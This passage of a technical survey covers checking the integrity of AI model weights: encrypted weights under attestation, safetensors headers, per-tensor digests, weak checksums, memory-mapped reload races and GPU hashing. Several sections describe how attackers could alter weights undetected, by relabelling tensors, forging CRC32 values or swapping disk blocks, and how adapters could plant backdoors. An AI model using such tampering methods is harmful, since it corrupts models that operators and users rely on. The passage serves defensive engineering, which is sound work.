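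Attestation here proves to the model owner that the right software is requesting the key. The host can see the encrypted weights and the messages, but can't read either. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* describes a similar design, in which the weights stay encrypted until after boot, whether they are stored in the machine's image, on mounted storage or on a server. In the version in NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, a key manager from the security company Fortanix releases the key only after checking evidence from both the CPU and the GPU.

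Neither design guarantees integrity. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call for "strong encryption" without requiring authentication tags, and NVIDIA's lifecycle page doesn't specify a cipher. An implementer who chose AES-XTS would keep the weights secret but couldn't detect tampering.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that weights are large enough to exceed a cipher's usage limits. AES-GCM can encrypt at most about 69 GB as one message, so the 554 GB model has to be split. With random nonces, the usual limit is 2^32 messages per key. At 4,096 bytes per message, one copy of the model takes about 135 million messages, so a key can encrypt only 31 full copies. With 1 MiB messages, it could encrypt about 8,000.

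### What a tag proves to an outsider

A customer of such a service can't check the tags, because checking them requires the key, which would also let the customer decrypt the weights. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists model keys among the things the customer doesn't get.

Even a customer who had the key would learn little about which model is running, because anyone with the key can encrypt any weights and produce valid tags for them. The owner, or a thief who obtained the key, could substitute a smaller model and every tag would still pass. Publishing the encrypted files doesn't prove which weights they contain either. With AES-GCM, someone who chooses two keys can construct a single ciphertext and tag that decrypt without an error under both keys, to different data.

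A digest fills this gap, and Linux can combine one with encryption. *SGX-LKL* (2019), a system for running Linux programs in Intel's protected enclaves, can use dm-crypt with dm-verity instead of dm-integrity. On ext4, fs-verity works with the file system's own encryption. The kernel decrypts each block before checking it, so the file digest depends only on the weights, not on the key. The owner can publish that digest and have the measured boot code enforce it. A thief with the encryption key can then read the model but can't replace it, and customers can confirm that the weights haven't changed since the day before.

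## Digests for individual tensors in safetensors and other formats

dm-verity and fs-verity protect disks and files, so their digests depend on how someone has packed the weights. If a publisher moves the same parameters from 64 files into 100, every file digest and root hash changes, although the model is the same. A digest of each tensor stays the same. It also suits the loader, which already handles the weights one tensor at a time. But a tensor also has a name, a number format and a shape, and several existing tools hash only its bytes.

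### The layout of a safetensors file

Many open models come as safetensors files. PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes the format as a replacement for pickle, an older Python format that can run arbitrary code as it loads. The first 8 bytes of a safetensors file give the length N of the header, as an integer with its lowest byte first. The next N bytes are the header, written in JSON. The rest is the byte buffer, which holds the raw numbers.

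The file below has two tensors in F16, a 16-bit floating-point format. Tensor a holds the values 1 and 2, and tensor b holds 3 and 4.

| Position | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | 70 00 00 00 00 00 00 00, which means N = 112 |
| 8–119 | the header, 107 characters and 5 spaces |
| 120–123 | 00 3C 00 40, tensor a |
| 124–127 | 00 42 00 44, tensor b |

The header reads:

```
{"a":{"dtype":"F16","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[0,4]},
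 "b":{"dtype":"F16","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[4,8]}}
```

(In the file it is a single line.) For each tensor, the header gives the number format, the shape, and the start and end of its data. According to docs.rs' *Crate safetensors*, these positions count from the start of the buffer, and the end is one past the last byte, so the size is the end minus the start. The buffer stores each number with its lowest byte first and each matrix row by row, so the format and shape determine how to read the bytes. A header can also have a `__metadata__` entry for free-form text.

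The header gives the location of every tensor, so a loader that has read it can fetch any one of them. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* shows how to load a single tensor, or a slice of one, without loading the rest of the file.

### Which files the format excludes

A loader has to parse the header before it can find any tensor, and an attacker may have written that header. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed the safetensors library, and its *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) lists ten findings, none of high severity and nine of them about data validation. The library did not check the tensor positions closely enough against the size of the data section, so someone could append other data to a valid file. One program might then read the file as safetensors while another read it as a different file type. The format now requires the tensors to cover the whole buffer without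 holes, which leaves no room for hidden data.

Parsers also reject headers that are too long, are not valid JSON or do not start with an opening brace. The size limit for headers is 100 MB, according to PyTorch. OCaml's *package nx*, an independent parser, has separate errors for an incomplete buffer, an invalid shape or position, and numeric overflow. Overflow matters because a shape of 2^32 by 2^32 has 2^64 elements, which wraps around to zero in 64-bit arithmetic. Without a check, a parser could treat the tensor as empty.

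The specification forbids two tensors with the same name but warns that some parsers may not enforce this. If a checker used the first of two entries with the same name and the loader used the second, the loaded tensor would be unchecked. A checker therefore has to reject repeated names itself.

A safetensors file can be valid and still be useless. The forum thread *Out-00136.safetensors seems to be corrupted with only 16bytes* discusses a valid file that has no tensors, only a header length, a pair of braces and six spaces. The format also doesn't restrict the values in a tensor, so a tensor full of zeros is valid.

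### Storing a digest in the header

The safetensors specification gives each tensor three fields (format, shape and positions), none of which is a digest. Publishers can instead put a digest in the free-form metadata. For example, the metadata that Hugging Face shows for Stability AI's image model SDXL has an entry named modelspec.hash_sha256.

A digest stored inside a weight file can't cover the whole file, because writing it there would change the file's digest. Stability AI therefore publishes two digests for its models, one of the complete file and one of the saved tensors alone. Editing the description in the header doesn't change the second digest. Like any digest stored with the weights, the copy inside the file protects only against accidental changes.

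### How a swap passes unnoticed

A script on Hugging Face, copied from a training tool for image models, contains two functions for hashing a model. The older one reads only 64 KiB of data, starting 1 MiB into the file, so it misses changes anywhere else. It keeps 8 hexadecimal digits of the SHA-256 digest. The newer one skips the header and hashes everything after it.

In the two-tensor file, the newer function hashes the last eight bytes. If an attacker swaps the names a and b in the header, the buffer and the digest stay the same, but the loader now reads a as 3 and 4 and b as 1 and 2. The loader is unlikely to detect such a swap in a real model, because matrices with the same role in different layers usually have the same shape and format.

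The attacker could also leave the names alone and change F16 to BF16, another 16-bit format, which uses more bits for the exponent. Tensor a then contains 0.0078125 and 2 instead of 1 and 2, and tensor b contains 32 and 512 instead of 3 and 4. The change adds two letters to the header, so the attacker removes two padding spaces to keep the file 128 bytes long. The digest of the buffer is again unchanged.

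Hashing the bytes of each tensor separately solves only part of the problem. If the checker only looks for each digest in a trusted list, the swap still passes. If the list ties each digest to a name, the check catches the swap but misses the change of format. It also misses a change of shape, since a 2-by-3 matrix and a 3-by-2 matrix can have the same bytes.

### A digest that covers the whole tensor

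A sound digest has to include everything that determines what the tensor means. Let n be the tensor's name, f its number format, s₁ to s_k its dimensions and B its bytes. Then one suitable definition is:

t = H(label ‖ len(n) ‖ n ‖ len(f) ‖ f ‖ k ‖ s₁ ‖ … ‖ s_k ‖ len(B) ‖ B)

Here len is a length in bytes, and every length, count and dimension is an 8-byte integer. The label is a fixed string that marks the input as a tensor, so that nobody can pass off other hashed data as one.

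Including the lengths ensures that different tensors always give different inputs to the hash. If the publisher joined the name and shape as text without the lengths, the inputs for a tensor named w1 with 12 elements and a tensor named w11 with 2 elements would both begin with w112.

The publisher then signs a list of all the names and their digests, together with the model's version. A loader should accept the model only if every name on the list occurs exactly once and no other tensor is present. Otherwise an attacker could delete a tensor, and some software would leave that part of the model at its random starting values and only print a warning.

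Alternatively, the list can include the name, format and shape of each tensor next to a plain digest of its bytes. This is just as secure, because the signature covers the whole entry and the loader can compare each part. It is also more flexible, because the digest still matches if somebody renames the tensor.

For safetensors, an even simpler method is for the publisher to sign a digest of the complete header and a digest of each tensor's bytes. The header already contains the tensors' names, formats, shapes and positions, and the loader can check the header before parsing it. But the signed list then applies to only one set of files, because splitting the model differently changes the header digests.

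### Checksums and cryptographic digests

All these designs need a cryptographic hash function, but some tensor tools use faster functions meant to detect accidental damage. CRC32, the best known, returns 32 bits, so random damage has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of leaving the value unchanged. That is good enough for most storage errors. Fast versions can exceed 20 GB/s on one core and could process the 554 GB model in less than 28 seconds, compared with 277 seconds for SHA-256.

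An attacker can get around CRC32 with simple algebra. For a change d to data x of fixed length,

CRC(x ⊕ d) = CRC(x) ⊕ L(d)

where ⊕ is bitwise exclusive or and L is a linear function. The attacker first makes whatever change they want. They then choose, say, 64 other parameters and solve 32 linear equations to find which of their lowest bits to flip so that the checksum returns to its old value. Those extra flips have almost no effect on a model with a trillion parameters.

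Some checksums also miss simple accidental corruption. The Eclectic Light Company's *How should we check the integrity of important files?* (2023) gives the example of the Fletcher checksum, which is the same for a block of all 0 bits and a block of all 1 bits. A tensor of zeros could therefore turn into all 1 bits, which in F16 means "not a number", and still pass the check.

xxh64 and xxh3 return 64 bits and are very fast, but neither is designed to resist an attacker. SHA-1 was once a cryptographic standard, but in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 digest, so it no longer protects against a dishonest publisher. Users often have to know these differences themselves. Civitai's *ModelHash*, for instance, describes how the model-sharing site offers SHA-256, BLAKE3 and CRC32 values for the same file, but only the first two can show that nobody has tampered with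 it.

### Tensorizer and its hash option

Tensorizer is a loader from the cloud company CoreWeave with its own file format. According to vLLM's *Loading Models with CoreWeave's Tensorizer*, vLLM can use it to load tensors directly to the GPU. A Tensorizer file can contain a hash for each tensor, and the `verify_hash` option makes the loader check the hashes.

The option is off by default, according to an individual researcher's unconfirmed report, Hugging Face's *Tensorizer .tensors Cross-Tensor OOB Read / Uninitialized Heap Disclosure*. Another unconfirmed report, Hugging Face's *Tensorizer Header Length Parser PoC*, describes a file with an altered tensor header that loaded with a wrong value even when the option was on. If that is correct, the hash check, like the bytes-only digest in the two-tensor example, doesn't cover everything that determines the loaded values. Even a complete check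 would detect only accidental damage, because the expected hashes are stored in the same file.

Tensorizer can also encrypt the weights in chunks, each with its own authentication tag. CoreWeave's *Tensorizer* warns that the tags don't authenticate the tensors' names, formats, shapes or sizes, or the stored hashes. They also don't prevent an attacker from reordering chunks or cutting some off. Someone without the key could therefore relabel the tensors, even though they couldn't read the weights.

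CoreWeave's published loading times for Tensorizer probably exclude hash checking, because it is off by default and the page doesn't mention it. On an NVIDIA A100 GPU, Tensorizer loaded OPT-30B in a median of 23.2 seconds, compared with 36.8 for safetensors. With 16-bit parameters the model takes up about 60 GB, so Tensorizer loaded it at roughly 2.6 GB/s. One core hashing at 2 GB/s would need 30 seconds, longer than the load itself, but two cores could keep up if they hashed while the data arrived.

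Hashing needs more cores to keep up with faster loads. CoreWeave's *tensorizer 2.12.1* (2026) includes a benchmark in which an earlier release loaded from a local file at about 4.6 GiB/s in its fastest mode, and three cores could hash at that speed. CoreWeave also reports about 5 GB/s over a fast network for a 20 GB model.

### gguf-hash and other tools

llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models on ordinary computers, uses a format called GGUF. A GGUF file combines the tensors with a store of settings, which usually includes the tokenizer. The project's *llama-gguf-hash* tool prints a hash for each tensor and another for all the tensors together. A user can save the output as a manifest and later check a file against it.

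According to the gguf-hash documentation, ordinary programs such as sha256sum hash the entire file, so they report a difference even when somebody has only updated the settings. gguf-hash ignores the settings and shows whether the tensor data is still the same, so it would not detect a tampered tokenizer. The documentation describes the hashed data as the "tensor payload", which suggests that the hash doesn't cover number formats or shapes either.

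By default, gguf-hash uses xxh64. A user who wants protection against an attacker has to select SHA-256, which the manual page in Debian's *llama-gguf-hash* (2026) still lists as an option. Because gguf-hash is a separate program, the file could change between the check and the load.

According to Ecosyste.ms' *GGUF Tools*, the third-party script gguf-checksum sorts a file's fields before computing a SHA-256 digest, so files with the same contents in a different order get the same digest. It can also hash a single tensor or setting. Its overall digest therefore seems to cover the settings as well, unlike gguf-hash's.

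Checking code also needs a rule for hashes that are missing or unfamiliar. Tensogram, a tensor format from the European weather centre ECMWF, stores a hash with each part of a file. An earlier version on docs.rs logged a warning and skipped the check if it didn't recognise the type of hash. An attacker could have turned off the check by putting a made-up hash type in the file.

The newer code in docs.rs' *tensogram 0.20.0* compares the stored hash strictly and treats zero as a mismatch, because otherwise an attacker could disable the check for one part by setting its hash to zero. However, the file can still be marked as having no hashes, and an attacker who can edit the file can write a matching hash anyway. A loader that relies on a signed list should refuse any tensor that has no entry or an unknown type of hash.

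Some serving software checks only whole files. Amazon's SageMaker, for example, has code that computes one SHA-256 digest of a complete pickled model and compares it with a value in a separate metadata file.

### What tensor digests make possible

With a digest for each tensor, a server that needs only some of the tensors can check just those. A Merkle tree over the file also allows this, but only for that file. Tensor digests still work after someone combines the files, splits them again or converts them to another format that keeps the tensors' bytes the same.

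A tensor's digest no longer matches once the tensor's bytes change. Quantizing a model gives every converted tensor a new digest, and the new digests can't show whether the quantized model came from the original. To check that, either the publisher has to sign a separate list of digests for the quantized version, or a user has to repeat the conversion and compare the results, which works only if the conversion always gives the same output.

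Repacking tensors can also change their names. GGUF files commonly use shorter tensor names than safetensors files, so digests that include the name won't match even if the bytes do. Listing the name separately from the digest of the bytes avoids this.

Comparing the digest lists from before and after a fine-tune also shows which tensors changed. If a company says it retrained only the last two layers, a customer with both lists can check whether any tensor in another layer is different. The comparison doesn't show how much a tensor changed, because one flipped bit and a complete retraining both produce a new digest. It is also less useful after a full fine-tune, which typically changes nearly every tensor.

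If a tensor is damaged, the loader can report its name and download only that tensor again instead of the whole file. For an average tensor in the running example, that is about 11 MB rather than 8.66 GB.

### The list and the largest tensor

That average assumes 50,000 tensors in the 554 GB model, in line with the tens of thousands that Zhu and colleagues found in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The digests alone take up 1.6 MB. With names, formats and shapes, the list might reach 7.5 MB, and one core can hash it in about 4 milliseconds to check the signature.

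| Method | Number of units | Digests for 554 GB | Largest unit to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-file digests | 64 | 2 KB | 8.66 GB |
| Tensor digests | 50,000 | 1.6 MB | about 2.3 GB |
| Merkle tree, 1 MiB blocks | 528,000 | 17 MB | 1 MiB |
| Merkle tree, 4 KiB blocks | 135 million | 4.36 GB | 4 KiB |

The largest tensor is often the embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for each token in the model's vocabulary. With 160,000 tokens and 7,168 numbers per token, roughly the dimensions of Kimi K2, the table takes 2.3 GB in a 16-bit format. A loader can't verify any part of the table until it has hashed all of it, so it must either hold the whole table in a protected buffer or copy the data onward and keep anything from using it until the check passes. Tensorizer already reserves a buffer as large as the largest tensor, so checking there would need little extra memory.

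Hashing each tensor separately takes the same total work as hashing whole files. Different cores can hash different tensors, so five cores can again keep up with the storage. The loader can hash each tensor in the buffer it copies from, so it reads the model only once. In the ideal case, the load still takes about 55 seconds, compared with 66 to 111 for a separate pass before loading. If the embedding table comes last, the load takes about a second longer, because SHA-256 can't spread the hashing of a single tensor over several cores.

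A server that needs an eighth of a matrix can read just that eighth from a safetensors file, but to check it against a tensor digest, it has to read and hash the whole matrix. The publisher can avoid this by building a Merkle tree over each tensor and listing the tree's root instead of an ordinary digest. With 1 MiB blocks, the server then has to read little more than its slice, provided the slice is made up of consecutive rows. A slice of columns includes part of every row, so the server may still have to read almost the entire matrix.

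## Lazy, memory-mapped and streamed loading

A loader that checks tensors as they arrive has to hash the same copy of the bytes that it sends to the GPU. Memory-mapped files make this difficult, because the operating system can drop the data and read it from disk again. Many newer loaders stream the weights through a small buffer of their own, where the check is convenient to do. Some can also bypass host memory, in which case the CPU never has the data to hash.

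### How a mapped file can change after the check

When a program memory-maps a weight file, the kernel reads each 4 KB page only when the program first touches it, usually along with some of the pages that follow. This lazy loading lets a program that needs only a few tensors read only part of the file. *CryptoTensors* (2025), a proposal for encrypted weight files, notes that encrypting the whole file, including the header, prevents lazy loading and memory mapping.

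The default safetensors loader memory-maps its files. Yoshimura, Chiba and colleagues (2025), in *Speeding up Model Loading with fastsafetensors*, found that the page cache grew as large as the model during loading, up to 328 GB for the 176-billion-parameter model Bloom, on a machine with 1.2 TB of memory. On a smaller machine, the kernel has to free memory. It can discard weight pages without saving them, because the program hasn't changed them, and read them from the disk again later.

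Suppose a script hashes a weight file, finds the right digest and starts a program that maps the file.

1. The program touches an address, and the kernel reads the correct page.
2. Memory runs short, and the kernel drops the page.
3. A malicious host changes the block on the disk.
4. The program touches the same address again, and the kernel reads the changed block.

The program gets no error or other notice of the second read. A weight it has already used now has a different value, although the program never wrote to it.

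This risk ends when loading does if the program copies the weights to a separate GPU, because it reads most pages only once. If the program instead computes on the CPU directly from the mapped file, it rereads the same pages for every word it generates, so the risk lasts as long as the program runs.

GPUs that share memory with the CPU can use mapped files in the same way. *The Ingestion Tax* describes a method that presents the mapped pages to the GPU as ordinary tensor storage, without copying them. With Qwen2.5-32B, the method produced the first word of an answer 6.4 times as fast as the standard loader. The kernel can still drop those pages and reread them from the file while the model is answering requests, so a check at start-up doesn't cover everything the GPU later uses.

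The mapped contents can change even if the kernel never drops a page. If another program overwrites part of the file, the change appears in the mapping because the two share the same pages. Linux's "private" mappings only keep the loading program's own changes out of the file, so they don't prevent this.

dm-verity and fs-verity close both holes. The kernel hashes the page again in step 4 and delivers an error instead of the changed data, and ordinary software can't overwrite the file.

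Without kernel support, the loader should copy the data from the mapping into its own memory, then hash and use that copy. If it hashes the mapped tensor and then copies it to the GPU, it reads the pages twice, and they could change between the two reads.

### Measuring once or at every access

Chantasantitam and colleagues measure a dataset once if it stays in protected memory, and at every read if it stays on outside storage. The same rule fits the loading of model weights. They built PAL*M on a confidential virtual machine with Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, mainly to prove facts about training, such as which dataset a company used.

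Training software usually reads the records of a dataset in random order, so an ordinary running hash would give a different result each time. PAL*M uses a multiset hash, whose result doesn't depend on the order:

M = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n)  (mod q)

Here dᵢ is the record at position i, q is a 2,048-bit prime, and h turns its input into a number below q. Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so the system can multiply in each record as it is read and has to store only the current product. Including the position prevents the host from delivering record 7 when the software requests record 3. Combining ordinary 32-byte digests with exclusive or would be faster, but an attacker could then use linear algebra to find altered records that give the same total.

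The multiplication takes most of the time. PAL*M needs about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record, whatever the software then does with the record. Training the small model GPT-2 took 425 minutes, including about 24 minutes of measuring. When the whole dataset was in protected memory, measuring it took 2.3 seconds. Collecting statistics about the dataset involves little work per record, and the multiset hash raised the running time of that task from 332 to 577 minutes. A version based on elliptic curves cut the task's measuring time by about 47%.

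PAL*M treats model weights as data in memory and hashes them once with SHA-256. This took about 27 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B, a 15 GB model. PAL*M increased the total time from 15 to 43 seconds for a run with one prompt and from 227 to 256 seconds for a session with 50. Hashing the 554 GB model at the same rate would take about 17 minutes, nearly four times the 277 seconds assumed for one core.

The design assumes that the weights fit in GPU memory. Chantasantitam and colleagues say that the multiset hash could also cover weights that stay in a mapped file, but they didn't test this. At 2.3 milliseconds per item, one core would take about 86 hours to process the example model in 4 KB pages. Treating each of its 50,000 tensors as one item would reduce this to about two minutes, plus the time to hash the data.

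A signed list of tensor digests suits weights better than a multiset hash. The loader has every tensor's expected digest in advance, so it can check tensors in any order and reject a bad one immediately. A multiset hash requires the software to read every record exactly once, can be checked only after the last record, and can't identify which record was wrong. For partial reads, Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend a Merkle tree.

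### Streamed loaders and their speeds

The default safetensors loader handles tensors one after another and often leaves fast drives idle. In tests by Yoshimura and colleagues, four drives that could deliver 28 GB/s together never exceeded 5 GB/s. Streamed loaders read several parts of the model at once and copy some to the GPU while others are still arriving.

Run:ai Model Streamer, an open-source loader from NVIDIA, uses several threads to read tensors into a buffer in host memory. The GPU fetches finished tensors from the buffer while the threads read more. With one thread, the streamer was hardly faster than the default loader, so nearly all of its speedup came from parallel reading.

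fastsafetensors, the loader that Yoshimura and colleagues developed at IBM, copies large groups of tensors to the GPU in one piece and separates them there. It loaded models 4.8 to 7.5 times as fast as the default loader. The loader in *ServerlessLLM* also reads in large chunks. Its smallest test model, OPT-2.7B, loaded 3.6 times as fast as with safetensors.

The table includes a fourth loader, InstantTensor, with figures from vLLM's *Loading Model Weights with InstantTensor*. The fastsafetensors row gives the complete start-up time of the inference server vLLM, while the other rows give only the loading time.

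| Loader | Model and hardware | Default loader | Streamed loader | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Streamer | Llama 3 8B, slower cloud disk | 48.0 s | 14.3 s | NVIDIA |
| Model Streamer | Llama 3 8B, faster cloud disk | 47.0 s | 7.5 s | NVIDIA |
| fastsafetensors | Llama 2 13B, one A100 GPU | 16.0 s | 6.9 s | Yoshimura and colleagues |
| InstantTensor | Qwen3-30B-A3B, one H200 GPU | 57.4 s | 1.8 s | vLLM |
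| InstantTensor | DeepSeek-R1, eight H200 GPUs | 160 s | 15.3 s | vLLM |

All these figures come from the loaders' developers or from projects that include them, and the ranking depends on the test. NVIDIA found Model Streamer faster than Tensorizer on every storage type it tested. *Breaking the Ice* compared the two in vLLM on a local drive and found Tensorizer the fastest, with only moderate gains for Model Streamer.

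The speeds also don't include integrity checks. NVIDIA says it ran Tensorizer without its optional hashing. On the faster cloud disk, Model Streamer loaded data at about 2 GB/s, and one core could have hashed it at that rate. InstantTensor loaded DeepSeek-R1 at 45 GB/s, and hashing at that rate would take 23 cores.

### Hashing in the stream

Streamed loaders already hold each piece of the model in host memory for a moment, so they can hash it there without a second read. The loader needs a signed list of digests and a buffer that no other program can write to. In a confidential virtual machine, the buffer has to be in private memory.

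1. Check the signature on the list. Read and check the header of each weight file before parsing it.
2. Read a chunk of the file into the private buffer.
3. Hash the chunk in the buffer.
4. Copy the chunk to the GPU from the same buffer.
5. Refill the buffer only after both the hash and the copy are complete.
6. When the whole model has passed through, confirm that every digest matches and that no tensor is missing or extra. Only then allow inference.

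If any digest is wrong, the loader discards everything it has placed on the GPU and stops.

Step 4 must not reread the file or a mapping of it, because the data could change between the check and the use. Step 5 matters because loaders reuse their buffers to save time. According to *RTP-LLM* (2026), a description of Alibaba's inference engine, the original fastsafetensors spent 600 milliseconds preparing each 2 GB buffer, so Alibaba's version reuses one buffer for many reads. If a new read overwrote the buffer after the hash but before the copy had finished, the GPU would receive bytes that the hash didn't cover.

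Chunks rarely line up with tensors. *InstantInfer* (2026), for example, cuts each file into equal chunks and works out in advance which tensors each one contains. A chunk may hold many small tensors or only part of a large one. A loader can still compute the SHA-256 hash of a tensor that spans several chunks, because it needs to keep only the hash's small internal state between them. fastsafetensors gives each reading thread a 160 MB buffer, and the 2.3 GB embedding table could pass through one such buffer in 15 pieces, as long as the loader hashes them in order.

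The loader can finish that table's digest only after reading the last of its 15 pieces, when the other 14 are already on the GPU. This is safe because no program computes with them until all the digests match. A Merkle tree would let the loader check each piece before copying it, but the loader would still have to wait for the rest of the model.

### How long the load takes

Let S be the model's size, r the speed of the storage, h the hashing speed of one core, k the number of cores and c the speed of the copy to the GPU. If each stage waits for the one before it to finish, the times add up:

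T = S/r + S/(k × h) + S/c

If the stages overlap, the slowest determines the total:

T ≈ max(S/r, S/(k × h), S/c)

The second formula leaves out the short time at the start and end when some stages are idle. In the running example, a 160 MB chunk takes 16 milliseconds to read, 80 to hash on one core and 3 to copy, so the formula is off by only about a tenth of a second.

The table applies both formulas to the whole 554 GB.

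| Cores for hashing | Stages one after another | Stages overlapped |
|---|---|---|
| None (no check) | 66 s | 55 s |
| 1 | 343 s | 277 s |
| 2 | 205 s | 139 s |
| 4 | 136 s | 69 s |
| 5 | 122 s | 55 s |
| 8 | 101 s | 55 s |

Five cores at exactly 10 GB/s are just enough to keep hashing from slowing the load, so a loader should use one or two more to allow for uneven work.

The loader needs at least r/h cores, where r is the read rate and h is the hash rate of one core, so faster storage requires more cores. fastsafetensors reached 26.4 GB/s from four drives, and hashing at that rate takes 14 cores with SHA-256 or seven with BLAKE3 at 4.3 GB/s per core. A confidential virtual machine that reads at 6.56 GB/s needs four cores for SHA-256.

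Hashing needs fewer cores to keep up with a slower loader. The existing loaders that Zhu and colleagues tested reached at most 4.8 GB/s, even when the files were already in memory, and three cores could hash at that speed if the loader left them free.

### GPUDirect Storage and dm-verity

GPUDirect Storage, which programs use through NVIDIA's cuFile library, lets the drive write the weights directly into GPU memory, bypassing host memory. This avoids a copy and reduces the load on the CPU, but it also removes the host memory buffer in which a loader could hash the data.

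GPUDirect Storage can't work with dm-verity, which hashes every block on the CPU. NVIDIA's guide doesn't mention dm-verity, but it rules out the direct path whenever the CPU has to examine the data, and it lists checksums on reads as an example. If an administrator has enabled compatibility mode, cuFile copies the data through a buffer in host memory instead; otherwise the read fails.

AMD's documentation for its equivalent, hipFile, is more specific. *Limitations* lists the device mapper, the part of Linux to which dm-verity belongs, among the layers that force a fallback. Another version of the page makes an exception for ordinary logical volumes on local drives but still excludes any other layer between the file system and the drive, and a dm-verity device is such a layer.

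The fallback is safe because the data then goes through the kernel as usual, where dm-verity checks it. However, the operator may notice only a drop in speed. One log in the NVIDIA forum thread *GPUDirect Storage issue on NVIDIA DGX A100 System* shows cuFile failing to identify a storage device and switching to ordinary reads.

Loading without the direct path may take only slightly longer. In tests by Yoshimura and colleagues, fastsafetensors read Llama-70B at 26.4 GB/s with GPUDirect Storage and 25.8 GB/s without it. GPUDirect Storage lowered the peak speed for Bloom, which was loaded onto eight GPUs split between two processors, with all the drives attached to one of them. Its main benefit was lower CPU and memory use, which helped when other jobs kept the machine busy. Hashing on the CPU uses some of the resources that the direct path would have saved, so the slowdown on a busy server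 is larger than the difference between these speeds.

An operator who wants to keep the direct path has to check the weights after they reach the GPU. This is consistent with NVIDIA's guide, because a checksum computed on the GPU doesn't require the data to pass through host memory.

### Several processes reading the same files

A server with eight GPUs typically runs one process per GPU. These processes often split each large matrix between them, so each process needs only part of it. *RTP-LLM* says that each process traditionally reads all the model files to extract its own parts.

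If eight processes each hashed everything they read, they would hash 4.4 TB in total for the 554 GB model and need 40 cores instead of five to finish in 55 seconds. dm-verity avoids most of this repetition when the processes map the same files, because the kernel checks a page once and then serves it to every process from the page cache.

Each process can also read only its own part of the files. In *DeepServe* (2025), a system for running models on shared hardware, the operator loads the files into the page cache in advance, and each process then reads the part it needs. A digest of a whole tensor can't verify only part of it, so this method needs either a Merkle tree or a check in the kernel. Hashing the files once when they enter the cache isn't enough, because the kernel may drop some pages before the processes use them.

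fastsafetensors divides the work by file instead. Each process reads different files to its own GPU, and the GPUs then exchange the parts they need over their fast direct links. The processes read and hash every byte once, about 69 GB each in the example, and whole-tensor digests work as usual. But each GPU now holds weights that other processes have checked. All eight processes therefore have to report success before any of them starts serving, and a failure in one has to stop the others.

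A new server can also copy the weights from one that is already running. *DeepServe* does this between AI accelerators, and Zhu and colleagues tested a similar feature for GPUs in the inference server SGLang. This copying doesn't read a file, so neither dm-verity nor fs-verity checks anything. If the weights on the first server have changed since it loaded them, the new server gets the changed version. The new server has to hash what it receives, or rely on attestation of the first server and a connection that detects tampering. Published file digests may not match the received weights, because the first server may have rearranged the tensors.

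### Weights that leave the GPU and return

Some servers move weights out of GPU memory and load them again when a request needs them, either because the whole model does not fit or because an idle model has to make room for another. The check these servers need follows from the rule in PAL*M.

The server doesn't need to rehash weights that stay in the private memory of a confidential virtual machine, because the host can't change them there. If the server drops the weights and later rereads the original files, it has to check every read. dm-verity does this automatically. A loader that hashes weights as they stream in has to keep the signed list of digests in protected memory and check each reload against it. It should keep using the list for the version it started with, because a reload after an update could otherwise mix tensors from two versions.

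A server may also write converted weights to disk to avoid repeating the conversion. The publisher's digests don't match these new files, so the server has to compute its own digests as it writes and keep them in protected memory. The server can also use these digests to detect when a host restores an older copy of the files.

The delay from hashing is harder to hide during service than at start-up. Suppose a request needs one 11 MB tensor that is on disk. At the speeds in the running example, reading it takes 1.1 milliseconds, copying it takes 0.2, and hashing it on one core takes 5.5. With no other tensor to process in the meantime, the check raises the delay from 1.3 to 6.8 milliseconds. A Merkle tree over the tensor would let five cores share the hashing and reduce the total to about 2.4 milliseconds. Keeping frequently used tensors in protected host memory avoids both the read and the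 hash.

*InstantInfer* supports switching to a different model without restarting the server, but the server must check all of the new model before its first request. If the server reports the model's digest to customers, it must also issue a new report, because the earlier one describes a model that is no longer running.

### Adapters loaded later

An adapter is a small set of additional weights that changes how a model behaves. Many services keep one large base model on the GPU and load a different adapter for each customer or task. An adapter could add a backdoor, but a check of the base model doesn't reveal that an adapter is in use, because the base model's files and digests stay the same.

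Each adapter therefore needs its own entry in a signed list, with the digest of the base model it belongs to. The loader has to check an adapter every time it reads one from outside storage and refuse any that isn't listed. PAL*M's measurements for fine-tuning include a separate digest for an adapter, and a service that reports its model to customers can include one too. A report issued before the adapter was loaded doesn't cover it, so the customer needs either a new report or proof that the server accepts only adapters from a fixed list.

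Adapters load so quickly that hashing one can take longer than loading it. *ServerlessLLM* loaded a 1 GB adapter for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in 83.5 milliseconds, compared with 370 milliseconds for safetensors. One core takes 500 milliseconds to hash 1 GB with SHA-256. If each tensor has its own digest, six cores could hash the adapter in parallel in about 83 milliseconds as the data arrives. A service that switches between a few popular adapters can keep them in protected memory after the first check and avoid hashing them again.

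## Hashing the weights on the GPU

When a drive writes weights directly into GPU memory, bypassing the CPU, the GPU can hash them after they arrive. Hashing on the GPU also checks the copy from host memory to the GPU, which neither dm-verity nor a streaming loader does. But a GPU gets its speed from running thousands of slow threads in parallel, so the hash computation must split into thousands of independent pieces.

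### One thread for each block

In GPU programming, a kernel is a program that runs on the GPU, and is unrelated to the operating system's kernel. On NVIDIA GPUs, threads run in groups of 32, and all the threads in a group carry out the same instruction at the same time on different data. Hashing suits this design because SHA-256 goes through the same steps whatever the data is, so threads hashing blocks of equal length run the same instructions throughout.

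Sentry, the system by Gan and Ghodsi, builds a binary Merkle tree with two kernels:

1. In the block-hashing kernel, each thread hashes one block of 8,192 bytes and writes the digest to the GPU's main memory.
2. In the reduction kernel, each thread hashes two neighbouring digests into one and puts the result in a small, fast memory that it shares with up to 511 other threads. Half of those threads then combine the results in pairs, then a quarter of them, until the group has a single digest.
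3. The reduction kernel runs again on the digests from all the groups, until only the root is left.

A full group of 512 threads turns 1,024 digests into one. GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters, has about 786,000 blocks if each parameter takes 4 bytes. The first run of the reduction kernel reduces their digests to 768, and the second produces the root. The reduction adds little work because SHA-256 takes 129 steps for a block and only two for a pair of digests.

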